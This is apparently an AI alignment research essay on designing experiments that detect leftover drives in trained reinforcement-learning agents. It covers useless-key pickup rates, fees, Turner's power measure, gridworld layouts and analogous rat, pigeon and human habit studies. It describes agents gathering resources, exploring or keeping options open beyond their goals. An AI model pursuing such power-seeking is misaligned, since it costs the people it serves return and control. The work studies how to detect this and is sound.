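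This method fails when the agent does not respond to the fee. If a network picks up the key 77% of the time whatever the fee, the slope is zero and no indifference price exists. Statistical software may still report one because, as Hess warns, estimated valuations can grow without bound as the cost coefficient approaches zero. A flat curve suggests a habit set off by the sight of the key, or a network that isn't using the part of its goal that sets the fee. If the rate is flat and close to 100%, the drive may outweigh every fee tried so far, and the experimenter should raise the fee before drawing a conclusion.

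An agent that mistakes the new goal for an old one can also produce a sloping curve. If the penalty for getting the key is a detour that the agent can see, the agent will weigh the detour against the benefit the key used to have. With a b of 1, it becomes indifferent at a penalty of 1, and an experimenter who assumed that b was zero would report a very large drive. An indifference point close to the key's old benefit is therefore a reason to suspect that the agent did not read the new goal.

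Trained networks do become less likely to pursue a goal as it takes more steps to reach. Peli and Alex analysed a maze network from the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, which had learned to find cheese in a small region at the top right. They ran it in 10,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The network's chance of getting the cheese fell smoothly as the number of steps to it rose. When they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the network reliably became less likely to head for it. Training had rewarded getting the cheese, so this decline does not measure a leftover drive.

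The straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner also affected the choice, although it makes no difference to the discounted return. Moving the key to lengthen a detour may therefore change the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the detour's length. Adding walls and leaving the key in place avoids some of this. Peli and Alex also recommend looking at the first move at the fork, because a longer path gives an erratic network more chances to take a wrong step.

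A six-step detour reduces the return by about a quarter when the discount factor γ is 0.95, but by only 0.6% when γ is 0.999, the value Langosco and colleagues used in training. Their chest-opening agent lost very little return by collecting surplus keys, so its detours reveal little about how much it would give up to get them. A penalty in the reward gives the experimenter better control over this loss.

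Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a deeper objection to inferring motives from a curve. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour, and show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the same policy, much like a habit. Behaviour that seems to maximise one reward also fits the opposite reward, if the planner always chooses the worst action by that reward. On that reading, an agent that goes out of its way to collect useless keys hates keys and is very bad at avoiding them. Watching the agent in more environments need not rule this out, and neither does a preference for simple explanations.

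The choice model avoids the problem only by assuming that a higher value makes an option more likely. This assumption is acceptable for a residual drive, because the term describes what the agent does when a resource is useless. An agent that likes keys and an agent that dislikes keys but chooses against its own preferences would gather the same useless keys, and either would need correcting. However, the result does rule out any claim that a cost curve shows what the network "really" wants.

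### Zero-benefit goals and penalty goals

A zero-benefit goal is the more sensitive test for a weak drive because no penalty opposes the drive. With β = 4, an agent with λ = 0.05 takes the key 55% of the time when there is no penalty, against 50% for an agent with no drive. At a penalty of 0.6, the rates are 10% and 8%. Detecting the difference takes about 1,600 episodes from each agent without the penalty and about 4,700 with it. The contrast is greater for a more consistent agent. With β = 40, an agent with the same weak drive takes the key 88% of the time without the penalty and almost never with it, so an experimenter who used only the large penalty would conclude that the agent had no drive.

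The drawback of a useless key that carries no penalty is that taking it and leaving it are both optimal. The model chooses between them at random, but a real network might always turn left at a fork, and it would then pick up every key on the left and none on the right. Neither result would show whether the network has a drive to collect keys.

Under a penalty goal, collecting the resource and leaving it are not tied, because every pickup lowers the return by a known amount. The experimenter can therefore calculate how much return the behaviour loses. At a penalty of 0.6, the agent with β = 4 and a drive of 0.3 loses about 0.14 per episode. The agent with no drive loses 0.05, all of it through inconsistency, so the drive accounts for the other 0.09 of the first agent's loss.

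A very small fee has some of the advantages of both a free key and a large fee, provided the agent is consistent enough for the fee to affect its choices. With a β of 40 and a fee of 0.02, an agent with no drive takes the key 31% of the time and an agent with a λ of 0.05 takes it 77% of the time. With a β of 4, the same fee changes almost nothing. Since the experimenter doesn't know β in advance, a sensible series of tests starts with a free key, continues with a few small fees and ends with one large enough that the agent should still take the key only out of habit or because of a misreading.

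### What to compare the pickup rate with

A pickup rate of 30% could be high or low, depending on the maze. One reference point is the optimal policy for the test goal, which leaves the key alone whenever taking it would lower the return. The experimenter can also compare the agent's return with the optimal return to calculate how much the agent lost. Under a zero-benefit goal, several optimal policies may have different pickup rates, so it helps to work out the whole range.

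A random policy gives a baseline for how often an agent would pick up the key by chance. It also helps check competence, because an agent that reaches its new goal hardly more often than a random policy probably picks up keys only by wandering into them. MacDermott and colleagues include this comparison in their measure, which scores how much better a proposed goal predicts an agent's actions than a uniform random policy does. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent seeks the resource or avoids it.

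A trained agent can also be compared with the other extreme, a policy built only to gather. The original proposal for the maze of keys and chests, which Langosco and colleagues later put into practice, suggested writing two agents by hand, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. A trained agent that behaved more like the key collector would have learned the wrong goal. The key collector also shows how many keys an agent could have picked up in the time available. The comparison is more useful at several fees than at one, because an agent with a modest drive will resemble the key collector when keys are free and the optimal policy when the fee is high.

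None of these policies has the trained agent's own quirks, such as a tendency to turn left. To account for those, the experimenter needs to test the same agent in a matched scene without the resource. Arghal and colleagues built a grid with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them, then ran the model again in an identical grid with no key. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it could not see the coin. Either method gives a base rate of accidental contact for the particular layout.

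Comparing the pickup rate with the base rate can reveal a drive even when the pickup rate alone suggests a slight reluctance. Suppose an agent picks up a useless key in 40% of episodes, but crosses the same square in only 20% of episodes in the matched maze without a key. The log-odds are −0.41 with the key and −1.39 without it, a difference of 0.98. Since the route and its cost are the same in both mazes, this difference equals βλ in the model. With a β of 4, the drive λ is about 0.25.

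### Why networks are the unit of statistics

Running a trained network for more episodes gives a more precise estimate of that network's pickup rate, but it doesn't show whether the same training procedure would produce a similar network next time. Langosco and colleagues note that a deep network can learn many patterns that explain its training data equally well. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights may therefore learn different patterns.

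Suppose a training procedure gives half of its networks a drive of 0.3 and the other half none. With a β of 4 and a free, useless key, the average pickup rate across networks is 63%. An experimenter who tests one network for 10,000 episodes will measure its rate to within about half a percentage point, but that rate will be either 77% or 50%, each about 13 points from the average. Testing ten networks for 100 episodes each takes a tenth as many episodes and reduces the typical error to 4.5 points. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent evidence about the procedure would make a result that depends on one random start look almost certain. Peli and Alex's curve has this limitation because they ran all their mazes on a single network.

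Even testing ten networks leaves considerable doubt about rare drives. If a training procedure produces a drive in a quarter of its networks, a sample of ten will include none with the drive about 6% of the time. Each training run took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so training ten networks would take about 300 hours. Extra test episodes take very little processor time.

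Averaging the indifference price over networks can be misleading, because the price is a ratio and can be enormous for a network with a nearly flat cost curve. Helveston describes an extreme case from consumer research, in which the ratio has infinite variance if the value people place on a feature and their sensitivity to price are both normally distributed. One erratic network could then dominate the average. Helveston's remedy is to estimate the distribution of prices directly. A simpler precaution is to plot each network's cost curve separately and report the median price, along with the number of networks that had no price.

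## Building goals that make gathering, exploring or keeping options open useless or costly

A resource that helps with most goals need not help with all of them, and the exceptions can serve as test goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give "helps with most goals" an exact meaning. They define the power of a state s as an average over many reward functions R:

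POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_R [ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the return an agent would get from s by following the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state's reward. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is close to 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

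The key-and-door maze from the earlier examples fits on a grid 12 squares wide and 7 high. Squares are numbered by column and row from the bottom left, and the agent starts at (1, 1). A wall fills column 9 except for a locked door at (9, 7). The key is at (3, 7), the near goal at (8, 4) and the far goal at (12, 4), behind the door. The agent moves one square at a time, picks up the key by walking onto it, and can then walk through the door. The near goal is ten steps from the start, or sixteen if the agent gets the key first. The far goal is twenty steps from the start, including the detour to the key. As before, reaching either goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.95.

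An agent that starts with a key can get a return of 0.60 under the near goal and 0.36 under the far goal. If the grid contains no key, the agent can still get 0.60 under the near goal but can only get 0 under the far goal. The key therefore raises the average attainable return over the two goals from 0.30 to 0.48, entirely because of the far goal. Since the key doesn't increase the attainable return under the near goal, that goal can serve as a test goal.

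A state's power depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to reach a dead end, the dead end has the most power. To show that keys were useful in training, an experimenter should average over the agent's training goals.

Even with a fixed set of goals, the more powerful state can be the wrong one to visit. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go to a state with a power of 3/4 that leads to three final states, or to a state with a power of 2/3 that leads to only two of them. Going to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

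The definition also assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. By that standard, anybody has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible one. Under this version, a key adds power only for an agent that has learned to use doors, so the test needs a resource that the agent knows how to use.

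### Useless, surplus and costly keys

The near goal makes the key useless, but it is not quite a zero-benefit goal, because the detour to (3, 7) lowers the agent's reward by 0.16. The experimenter can remove this penalty by moving the key to (4, 2), which lies on some of the shortest routes to the near goal. The far goal is still twenty steps away, so the key is worth as much for that goal as before.

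When the key lies on some of the shortest routes to the goal, an agent with no interest in it will still often pick it up. Of the 120 shortest routes to the near goal, 60 pass through the key's cell at (4, 2), so an agent that chooses one of these routes at random takes the key half the time. An agent that chooses at random between right and up at each step takes it a quarter of the time. Both agents are optimal, so the base rate has to be measured as how often the trained agent passes through that cell in the matched grid without the key.

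Making pickup a separate action prevents most of these accidental pickups. In the version of the task in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent collects the key by walking onto it, but in DoorKey, the standard version, it has to choose to pick the key up. This takes an extra step, so picking up a key lowers the reward by 0.03, even if the key is on the agent's way.

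Arghal and colleagues made a key useless by removing the door. This changes the layout, so an agent might behave differently only because the grid looks different.

With a surplus goal, the agent needs some of the resource, but more is available than it needs. If a second key lies at (6, 5), the agent can reach the far goal in twenty steps with either key, but needs twenty-four to collect both. Collecting the extra key lowers its return by 0.07. The experimenter can create a surplus by adding keys, as in the experiments with keys and chests by Langosco and colleagues, or by leaving all the keys in place and telling the agent to open one door rather than two. Matthews and colleagues' list of goals for Craftax includes exact counts, such as having four pieces of wood or having five.

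A penalty goal can require the agent to arrive empty-handed, but the size of the penalty depends on whether the agent can put the key down. If it can't, it forfeits the whole 0.60 by picking up the key. If it can, dropping the key takes only one step, and the agent loses 0.03 by picking up a key on its way.

Charging a fee for each item gives the experimenter finer control, but discounting shrinks the fee. With a discount factor of 0.95, a fee of 0.1 at step four lowers the return by only 0.08. The choice model measures cost in units of return, so to impose a cost of 0.3 at that step, the experimenter has to charge 0.3/0.95^4, or about 0.37.

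| Goal and position of the key | Return without the key | Return with the key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far goal, one key | 0 | 0.36 | +0.36 |
| Near goal, key on the way | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Near goal, key on the way, fee of 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| Near goal, key six steps out of the way | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| Near goal, arrive empty-handed, no dropping | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Far goal, second key four steps out of the way | 0.36 with one key | 0.29 with both | −0.07 |

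### Exploring a map that holds no surprises

Exploration is useless when the agent already knows everything that could affect its choices. In the grid, the experimenter can show the agent the whole map, including the target, and use the same layout in every episode. A sixteen-step tour of the room on the way to the near goal then lowers the return from 0.60 to 0.44.

An agent might take a long route only because it navigates badly. To distinguish this from a liking for exploration, the experimenter can penalize the agent for each new square it enters. With a penalty of 0.01 per square, the shortest route returns 0.52, and a tour that enters sixteen new squares returns 0.19 less. An agent that wastes the same six steps going back and forth between its first two squares loses only 0.14. As the penalty rises, an agent that likes exploring should enter fewer new squares, while one that merely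 navigates badly has no reason to change how much it goes back and forth.

The penalty for entering a new square should stay below about 0.08. Above that, the agent scores higher by staying where it is, because even the shortest route enters ten new squares. The experimenter should also mark visited squares on the map, since otherwise the agent may not be able to distinguish them from new ones.

Hidden information makes exploration useful again. Tarsney cites a theorem by I. J. Good that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. To make its value zero, the experimenter has to ensure that nothing the agent could discover would change its best action. Many standard environments don't meet this condition. For example, the agent in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment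 Generation* sees only a five-by-five area in front of it, so it may have to look around to find its goal.

An unclear instruction has the same effect as a hidden map. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its instruction refers to the near goal or to another square. Both are ten steps from the start, and they are six steps apart. Reading a sign to find out which is meant adds two steps, so an agent that reads it gets 0.95^12, or 0.54. An agent that goes straight to the near goal, and then on to the other square if necessary, gets 0.60 if the near goal was meant and 0.44 if it was not. If both readings are equally likely, that averages 0.52, so the agent should read the sign. It should skip the sign only if it is more than 63% sure that the instruction means the near goal. An experimenter who thinks the instruction is perfectly clear could easily mistake this detour for a drive to explore.

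### Paying to keep a way back

To test for a drive to keep options open, the experimenter can let the agent choose between committing early and accepting a lower return to delay the commitment. One way is to fence in the near goal and the square beside it, with two gates in the fence. The route through the first gate takes ten steps, but both gates lock behind the agent. Using the second gate adds two steps and leaves both gates open. Because the episode ends at the goal, being able to go back is useless, and taking the longer route lowers the return from 0.60 to 0.54.

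The way back becomes useful if the goal might change. Suppose the instruction sometimes switches to the far goal just as the agent enters the fenced area. An agent that took the short gate is then stuck and gets nothing, while one that took the long gate can still fetch the key and reach the far goal at step thirty, for a return of 0.21. The long gate is the better choice once the chance of a switch exceeds about 21%. An agent that knows the chance is zero and still takes the long gate gives up some return to keep options open that it cannot use.

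This comparison works because the agent can do everything after taking the long gate that it can do after taking the short one. Tarsney describes an agent's options as the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. When one set contains another, the larger set gives the agent more power, and an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it if it must give up the same amount for either.

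Many pairs of sets cannot be ranked in this way. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two situations, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first situation, because its chance of a good outcome is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which situation gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

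If an experimenter offers an agent a choice between a large room and a small room with different contents, the agent may choose the large room because it likes something there. The choice is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent values having options. To avoid this problem, the large room should contain everything that the small room does.

This condition is easy to break by accident. An agent that picks up a key and cannot put it down loses the option of finishing without the key, even though picking it up seems only to add options. Letting the agent drop the key at any time restores that option, though dropping it takes a step.

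Tarsney also describes a stronger kind of power, in which the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Money, energy and computing power may come close to this, because they can improve an agent's chances of success whatever its goal. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others benefits from a resource that gives it this kind of power, so the experimenter cannot make the resource useless just by choosing a different target. A key is easier to test because it does only one job. To test a drive for energy, the experimenter would have to limit how much energy can help or penalize the agent for taking it.

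Irreversible actions can also test for a preference for options. Turner and colleagues give the example of a vase in a room. Breaking the vase rules out every future in which it is whole, so optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it straight away. The experimenter can place a vase on the shortest route and give the agent a goal that has nothing to do with vases. If walking round the vase takes two more steps, an agent that does so gives up return to preserve an option that is worth nothing under its goal. The vase must not slow the agent down or block later moves, because the agent would then have an ordinary reason to walk round it.

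### Solving the task to check the design

Small grids have so few states that the experimenter can check the design exactly instead of relying on intuition. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes the state of a similar grid by the agent's coordinates, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. In the grid used here, the door opens for any agent with the key, so the agent's position and whether it holds the key are enough to describe the state. The agent can be in 55 positions without the key and 78 with it, which makes 133 states.

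The experimenter can solve the grid with a standard method called value iteration. It starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies

V(s) = max over a of [ r + γV(s′) ]

until the values stop changing. To find out what gathering is worth, the experimenter solves the grid twice. In one version, a wall covers the key's square, so the agent has to leave the key. In the other, the goal pays out only if the agent arrives with the key. At each state, the value with the key minus the value without it is the advantage of gathering.

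With the key at (3, 7) and the near goal, the advantage is −0.16 at the start and −0.07 on the square just below the key. It is zero on the two squares to the left of the key, where an agent can take the key without a detour because a shortest route to the near goal passes over it. No state has a positive advantage, so the agent never gains by fetching the key under this goal.

Checking only the start can be misleading. Under the far goal, starting with the key gives the agent no advantage, because the key lies on a shortest route to the door. But on the square beside the door, the agent can expect 0.70 with the key and 0.42 without it.

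The check has to use the same rules as the test, including the step limit and the reward rule. If an episode stops after fifteen steps, an agent that fetches the key from (3, 7) no longer reaches the near goal in time, and the reward it loses rises from 0.16 to 0.60. In the DoorKey tasks of *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), the reward for reaching the goal falls linearly with the number of steps. If it fell from 1 to 0 over 252 steps, with no further discounting, the six-step detour would reduce the reward by only 0.02.

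Random events can make an otherwise useless key useful. For example, a gate in front of the near goal might sometimes lock just as the agent arrives. Without the key, the agent has to walk back to (3, 7) and return, which takes sixteen more steps and leaves it with 0.26. Fetching the key first is worthwhile only if the gate locks more than 47% of the time. If the key is on the way at (4, 2), any chance of the gate locking justifies taking it, because doing so requires no extra steps. A rare event that the experimenter overlooked can therefore justify taking the key under a zero-benefit goal, even if the event is too unlikely to justify a detour.

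The experimenter can also test more than one layout. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) found only 48 distinct starting arrangements in the five-by-five version of DoorKey, so solving them all would be practical. To confirm that the key was useful on average in training, the experimenter could use POWERplay, an open-source toolkit from Gladstone AI that estimates power in Turner's sense for the states of a small environment.

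### Holding out a goal the agent can still understand

An experimenter can make a held-out goal understandable by building it from terms the agent knows from training. In XLand, the 3D environment of *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), goals combine simple conditions, such as holding an object, being near it or seeing it, with "and", "or" and "not". An experimenter could train an agent on three goals: be near a pyramid, be near a pyramid while holding a key, and be near a pyramid while not holding a ball. The held-out goal would be to be near a pyramid while not holding a key.

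XLand also includes a measure of the distance between two goals, which is the fraction of possible combinations of conditions in which only one of them gives a reward. For example, being near the pyramid and holding the key can each be true or false, which makes four combinations. "Near the pyramid" and "near the pyramid without a key" differ in one of the four, so their distance is 0.25. "Near the pyramid with a key" and "near the pyramid without a key" differ in two, so their distance is 0.5. XLand's designers used this kind of measure to keep validation games a minimum distance from the test games.

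Networks can often handle new combinations, but "not" is difficult for them. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) taught an agent in a simulated room to find every object in a set and to lift some of them. When they asked it to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. They also taught an agent to find various objects and, for some of these, to find "not" that object, with two objects in the room each time. The table gives its accuracy when the instruction negated an object that had never followed "not" in training:

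| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on new negations |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

After practice with only six objects, the agent scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so it was more likely than not to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. If that object were a key, the mistake would look just like a drive to get keys.

An agent trained on goals that penalize holding keys learns to leave keys alone under those goals, so a later test may only show that the training worked. But if training leaves such goals out, the agent may not know what they mean. Teaching "not" with a hundred other objects helps the agent understand the instruction, but it may also teach a general habit of leaving things alone, which could weaken the drive the experimenter wants to measure.

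A zero-benefit goal makes the dilemma easier to manage because it requires no negation. The experimenter could train the agent in some episodes with no key and a goal anywhere in the near room, and in others with a key and a goal behind the door. The agent learns to reach near squares and to use keys, but training never penalizes it for fetching a key it doesn't need. The test then puts a key and a near goal in the same grid for the first time. The agent could still take the key as a sign that its goal lies behind the door.

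To check for such mistakes, the test needs a neutral held-out goal of equal difficulty. If the critical goal is "near the pyramid and not holding a red key", the neutral one could be "near the pyramid and not holding a blue key", where blue keys were common in training but never opened anything. The blue key should take the red key's place in the same grid, so that the path lengths and the best possible return are identical. Neither negation should appear in training. An agent that obeys the blue instruction and breaks the red one has a problem specific to the useful key. Colour could still matter, so the experimenter should make blue keys the useful ones for half of the networks.

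Holding out an entire type of goal is riskier. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) removed some goal types from training and then tested agents on 4,096 tasks that used them. The agents did much worse than on the training tasks, even in the simplest set. They had to discover their goals by trial and error, so the gap doesn't show how well an agent would follow a new type of goal if told what it was. The evidence is more encouraging for agents that know the structure of their task. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports that such an agent, trained on two tasks, could solve a new task composed from them.

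The agent's view also affects how well it generalizes. Hill and colleagues trained agents to put objects on a bed, then tested them with objects they had lifted but never placed there. Agents that saw the whole grid from above succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 60% for agents with a five-by-five view centred on themselves. But a limited view hides part of the map, which gives the agent a reason to explore. The exploration test could use a room small enough to fit inside such a view.

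### Environments that could host the test

The XLand task "Stop Rolling" has much the same form as a penalty goal. The agent earns a reward while a purple sphere is off the red floor and the agent is not holding the sphere. The sphere starts at the top of a slope, so picking it up would be an obvious way to keep it off the floor. XLand's designers wrote this task by hand and kept it out of training. Agents in XLand earn reward at every moment the goal is met, so an agent that briefly picks up a forbidden object loses only the reward for that time. A test in XLand should therefore measure how long the agent holds the object as well as how often it picks it up.

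XLand's training method filters out tasks that the agent already does well on and tasks in which random actions score well. Goals that need no gathering are often easy, so the filter may remove many of the episodes that would teach an agent to leave useless objects alone. An experimenter would need to record which goals remained in training.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extends XLand with rules that change how objects behave, and still gives the agent an encoding of its goal. Neither version is open to outside researchers. XLand-MiniGrid, which is open source, combines the same idea with simple grids. It includes DoorKey and lets researchers write their own rules and goals. A single processor can run nearly a million training steps per second, which makes it practical to train many networks. By default, the environment hides the goal and the rules, so the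 agent has to experiment and exploring is useful. Researchers can also reveal them.

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the simulator can compute the exact sequence of subgoals for every XLand-MiniGrid task. An experimenter could use these sequences to find tasks that don't require a particular object, though the object might still save time. The agent can carry only one item, so holding a useless key also stops it from picking up anything else. New combinations of goals and rules can change how the world works as well as what earns a reward (*XLand-100B*, 2024), so a test for leftover drives should keep the rules fixed and change only the goal.

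XLand-MiniGrid has an empty goal, which is never satisfied. Every policy gets no reward under this goal, so whatever the agent gathers is useless. But because the agent cannot succeed, the experimenter cannot tell whether it understood the goal.

The goal-conditioned version of Craftax is better suited to surplus goals because the agent can carry many items and the goals specify exact amounts. Its worlds are far too large to solve exactly, and because they are new in each episode and partly hidden, they are poorly suited to testing for useless exploration. When an agent meets its goal, it immediately receives another one in the same world and keeps what it has gathered. Training treats this as the start of a new episode, so the agent gets no credit for gathering supplies that help with later goals. An experimenter who wants leftover wood to be useless should still reset the world after every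 goal.

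## Tests on animals and people that use the same logic

Psychologists can't give a rat a new goal, as an experimenter can with an artificial agent, so they change the value of what the rat is working for and watch whether it keeps working. Economists test people in a similar way, by removing every material reason to earn more, keep an option or be in charge. Animals and people have appetites and reflexes that a network in a grid does not, so these experiments can't predict what a trained agent will do. They are useful for designing tests and for seeing how a result can mislead.

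### Making a reward worthless

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter trains an animal to perform an action for a reward, makes the reward worthless, and then lets the animal perform the action without delivering any reward. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then taught some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. When the lever no longer produced anything, the rats averse to the earned food pressed it less than the others did. The rats must have known which food the lever used to produce, and that food's new value must have affected how much they pressed.

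The second food controls for illness and general loss of appetite. Every rat had learned to dislike one food, so these effects should have slowed both groups equally. Adams and Dickinson also confirmed in a later test that the two aversions were similarly strong.

A test with keys can use the same control. If an agent collects fewer keys under a new goal, it may have understood that keys are useless, or the unfamiliar goal may have disrupted its behavior in general. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by giving the agent another new goal that makes a different familiar object useless while keys stay useful. If the agent understands both goals, it should still collect keys under the second.

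A rat that keeps pressing is harder to explain. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that an animal can adjust only if it knows that the action produces the outcome and can judge the outcome by its current needs. Rats usually press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing after very long training. Researchers conclude that the pressing has by then become a habit.

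A rat that still liked the food would also keep pressing, so experimenters check how much of it the rat will eat. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats treated with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, ate fewer sucrose pellets than rats treated with ordinary salt. In a test without pellets, both groups still pressed equally often. The rats given lithium chloride were working for something they no longer wanted, which fits a habit rather than a drive. There is no eating to measure with keys, so the closest equivalent is to test whether the agent will get a key by a method it has never used for keys.

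When the lever delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion did press less than the others. An experimenter who had run only this test would have concluded that the rats had been acting on the pellets' current value all along. A simple calculation shows how quickly feedback can have this effect. Suppose a rat stores only one number, Q, for the value of pressing, and updates it after each press:

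Q ← Q + 0.1 · (r − Q)

Q starts at 1 for every rat, and a pellet is now worth 0 to the rats with the aversion. After seven presses that each deliver a pellet, Q is 0.48 for these rats and still 1 for the others. If the seven presses deliver no pellets, Q falls to 0.48 in both groups, so any difference between the groups must come from what the rats knew before the test.

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, draw the same contrast between two kinds of artificial agent. An agent that plans with a model of its world can adjust when the value of one state changes, because only a small part of the model needs updating. An agent that relies on stored values needs much more experience to adjust, because the change affects the values of many other states. In a key test, the experimenter can prevent further learning by not updating the network's weights, though an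 agent with memory might still learn within an episode.

### Long training and habits in people

Before de Wit and colleagues, only one published experiment, with 31 participants, had found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. De Wit's team tried to produce the effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016 and failed every time.

In the first, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist or the other. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that this wrist was safe. They delivered no shocks to the other wrist either, but did not tell the students. On average, pressing fell by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. The amount of practice did not significantly change this difference.

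The students with more practice pressed more for the connected wrist, and perhaps also for the disconnected one. If the experimenters had tested only the disconnected wrist, they might have mistaken a general increase in pressing for a habit. For the same reason, an experimenter who finds that longer training makes a network collect more useless keys should check whether it also collects more keys when they are useful.

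The second experiment used loud noises instead of shocks and gave one group 96 practice trials per signal over two days. After the experimenters removed one earpiece, pressing fell by 79% for that ear and did not fall for the other. In the third, 43 people learned which key to press for each of several logos to earn fictitious coins, with 32 or 160 repetitions per logo. The experimenters then announced a "stock market crash", after which pressing for some coins lost points. The last two experiments repeated the original study, in which people pressed keys for two snacks on one or three days and then ate one snack until they were full. Longer training did not lead to stronger habits in any of these experiments.

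Even 160 repetitions is not many, and de Wit and colleagues accept that more training might have had an effect. A network may fetch keys millions of times in training, so these failures are weak evidence about whether it will form a habit. They do show that an experimenter can't infer a habit from the number of repetitions and has to test for one.

Caution may explain some of the remaining presses. The students in the shock experiment rated their confidence that the disconnected wrist was safe at about 85 out of 100. Pressing the pedal had no penalty, so any doubt was a reason to press. This resembles gwern's argument that a sensible agent buys insurance. A small fee for each press would have made pressing as a precaution less attractive. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a related objection to earlier tests of this kind. It found that people whose behaviour seemed habitual knew about the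 outcomes, and this knowledge could have guided their behaviour.

Persistence can also come from weak control rather than a strong habit. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep performing actions whose outcomes have lost their value, and de Wit and colleagues think this may reflect trouble acting on goals. Similarly, an agent that collects useless keys could be making poor use of its goal input, even if it is only slightly attracted to them.

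### Pecks that cancel the food

If a light regularly comes on before food arrives, a pigeon will start pecking the light, even though the food would come anyway. In *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, Williams and Williams (1969) made each peck turn off the light and cancel the food. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014), most of the birds pecked less but did not stop, and lost a significant amount of food. Only one bird got more than 90% of the food available. This procedure, called omission training, is the closest animal equivalent of a penalty goal, because each peck at the light loses the bird a known amount of food.

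In a later experiment, Williams and Williams added a second light that came on and off with the first, but pecking it had no effect on the food. The pigeons came to prefer this light, and when the experimenters swapped the two lights' roles, the birds soon switched. They could choose where to peck even though they found it hard to stop pecking. A key test could offer a similar choice between a key with a fee and a free one. An agent that can't leave keys alone might still be able to choose the free one.

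The original result may not be typical of pigeons. In *Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective*, Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006) gave twelve pigeons 17 to 27 sessions of omission training. Pecking fell to an average of 1.3 pecks per minute, close to the estimated rate for birds with no reason to peck. Their procedure differed slightly in that a peck did not turn off the light.

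Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds also differed. In their computer model, one system plans ahead and learns that pecking cancels the food. The other attaches a value to the light, regardless of what the bird did, and draws the bird towards it. The model adds the two systems' outputs using a weight that varies between birds. Simulated birds that relied mainly on the second system lost almost half their food, while those that relied mainly on planning soon stopped pecking. The researchers set the parameters by hand to match the general pattern of the data, so the model shows only that this explanation could work.

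The model also explains why pecking might never die out. Whenever the bird holds back, food follows the light and the light's value rises. The bird is then more likely to peck, which cancels the food and lowers the value again. In a simplified version, the light's value v moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after food and towards 0 after a peck. If the bird pecks with probability p, the rises and falls balance when

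(1 − p)(1 − v) = p · v

or v = 1 − p. A bird whose chance of pecking equals the light's value therefore ends up pecking half the time. An agent that continues to learn during a test could get into a similar cycle.

Pecking might also be part of the way pigeons feed. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) found that rewards affected how often pigeons made long pecks but not short ones. They proposed that the short pecks come from the bird's normal feeding pattern. The birds might also have found it rewarding to turn off the light. In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz tested this by leaving the light on after a peck. The birds still pecked in 50% to 66% of trials, so they did not need that reward.

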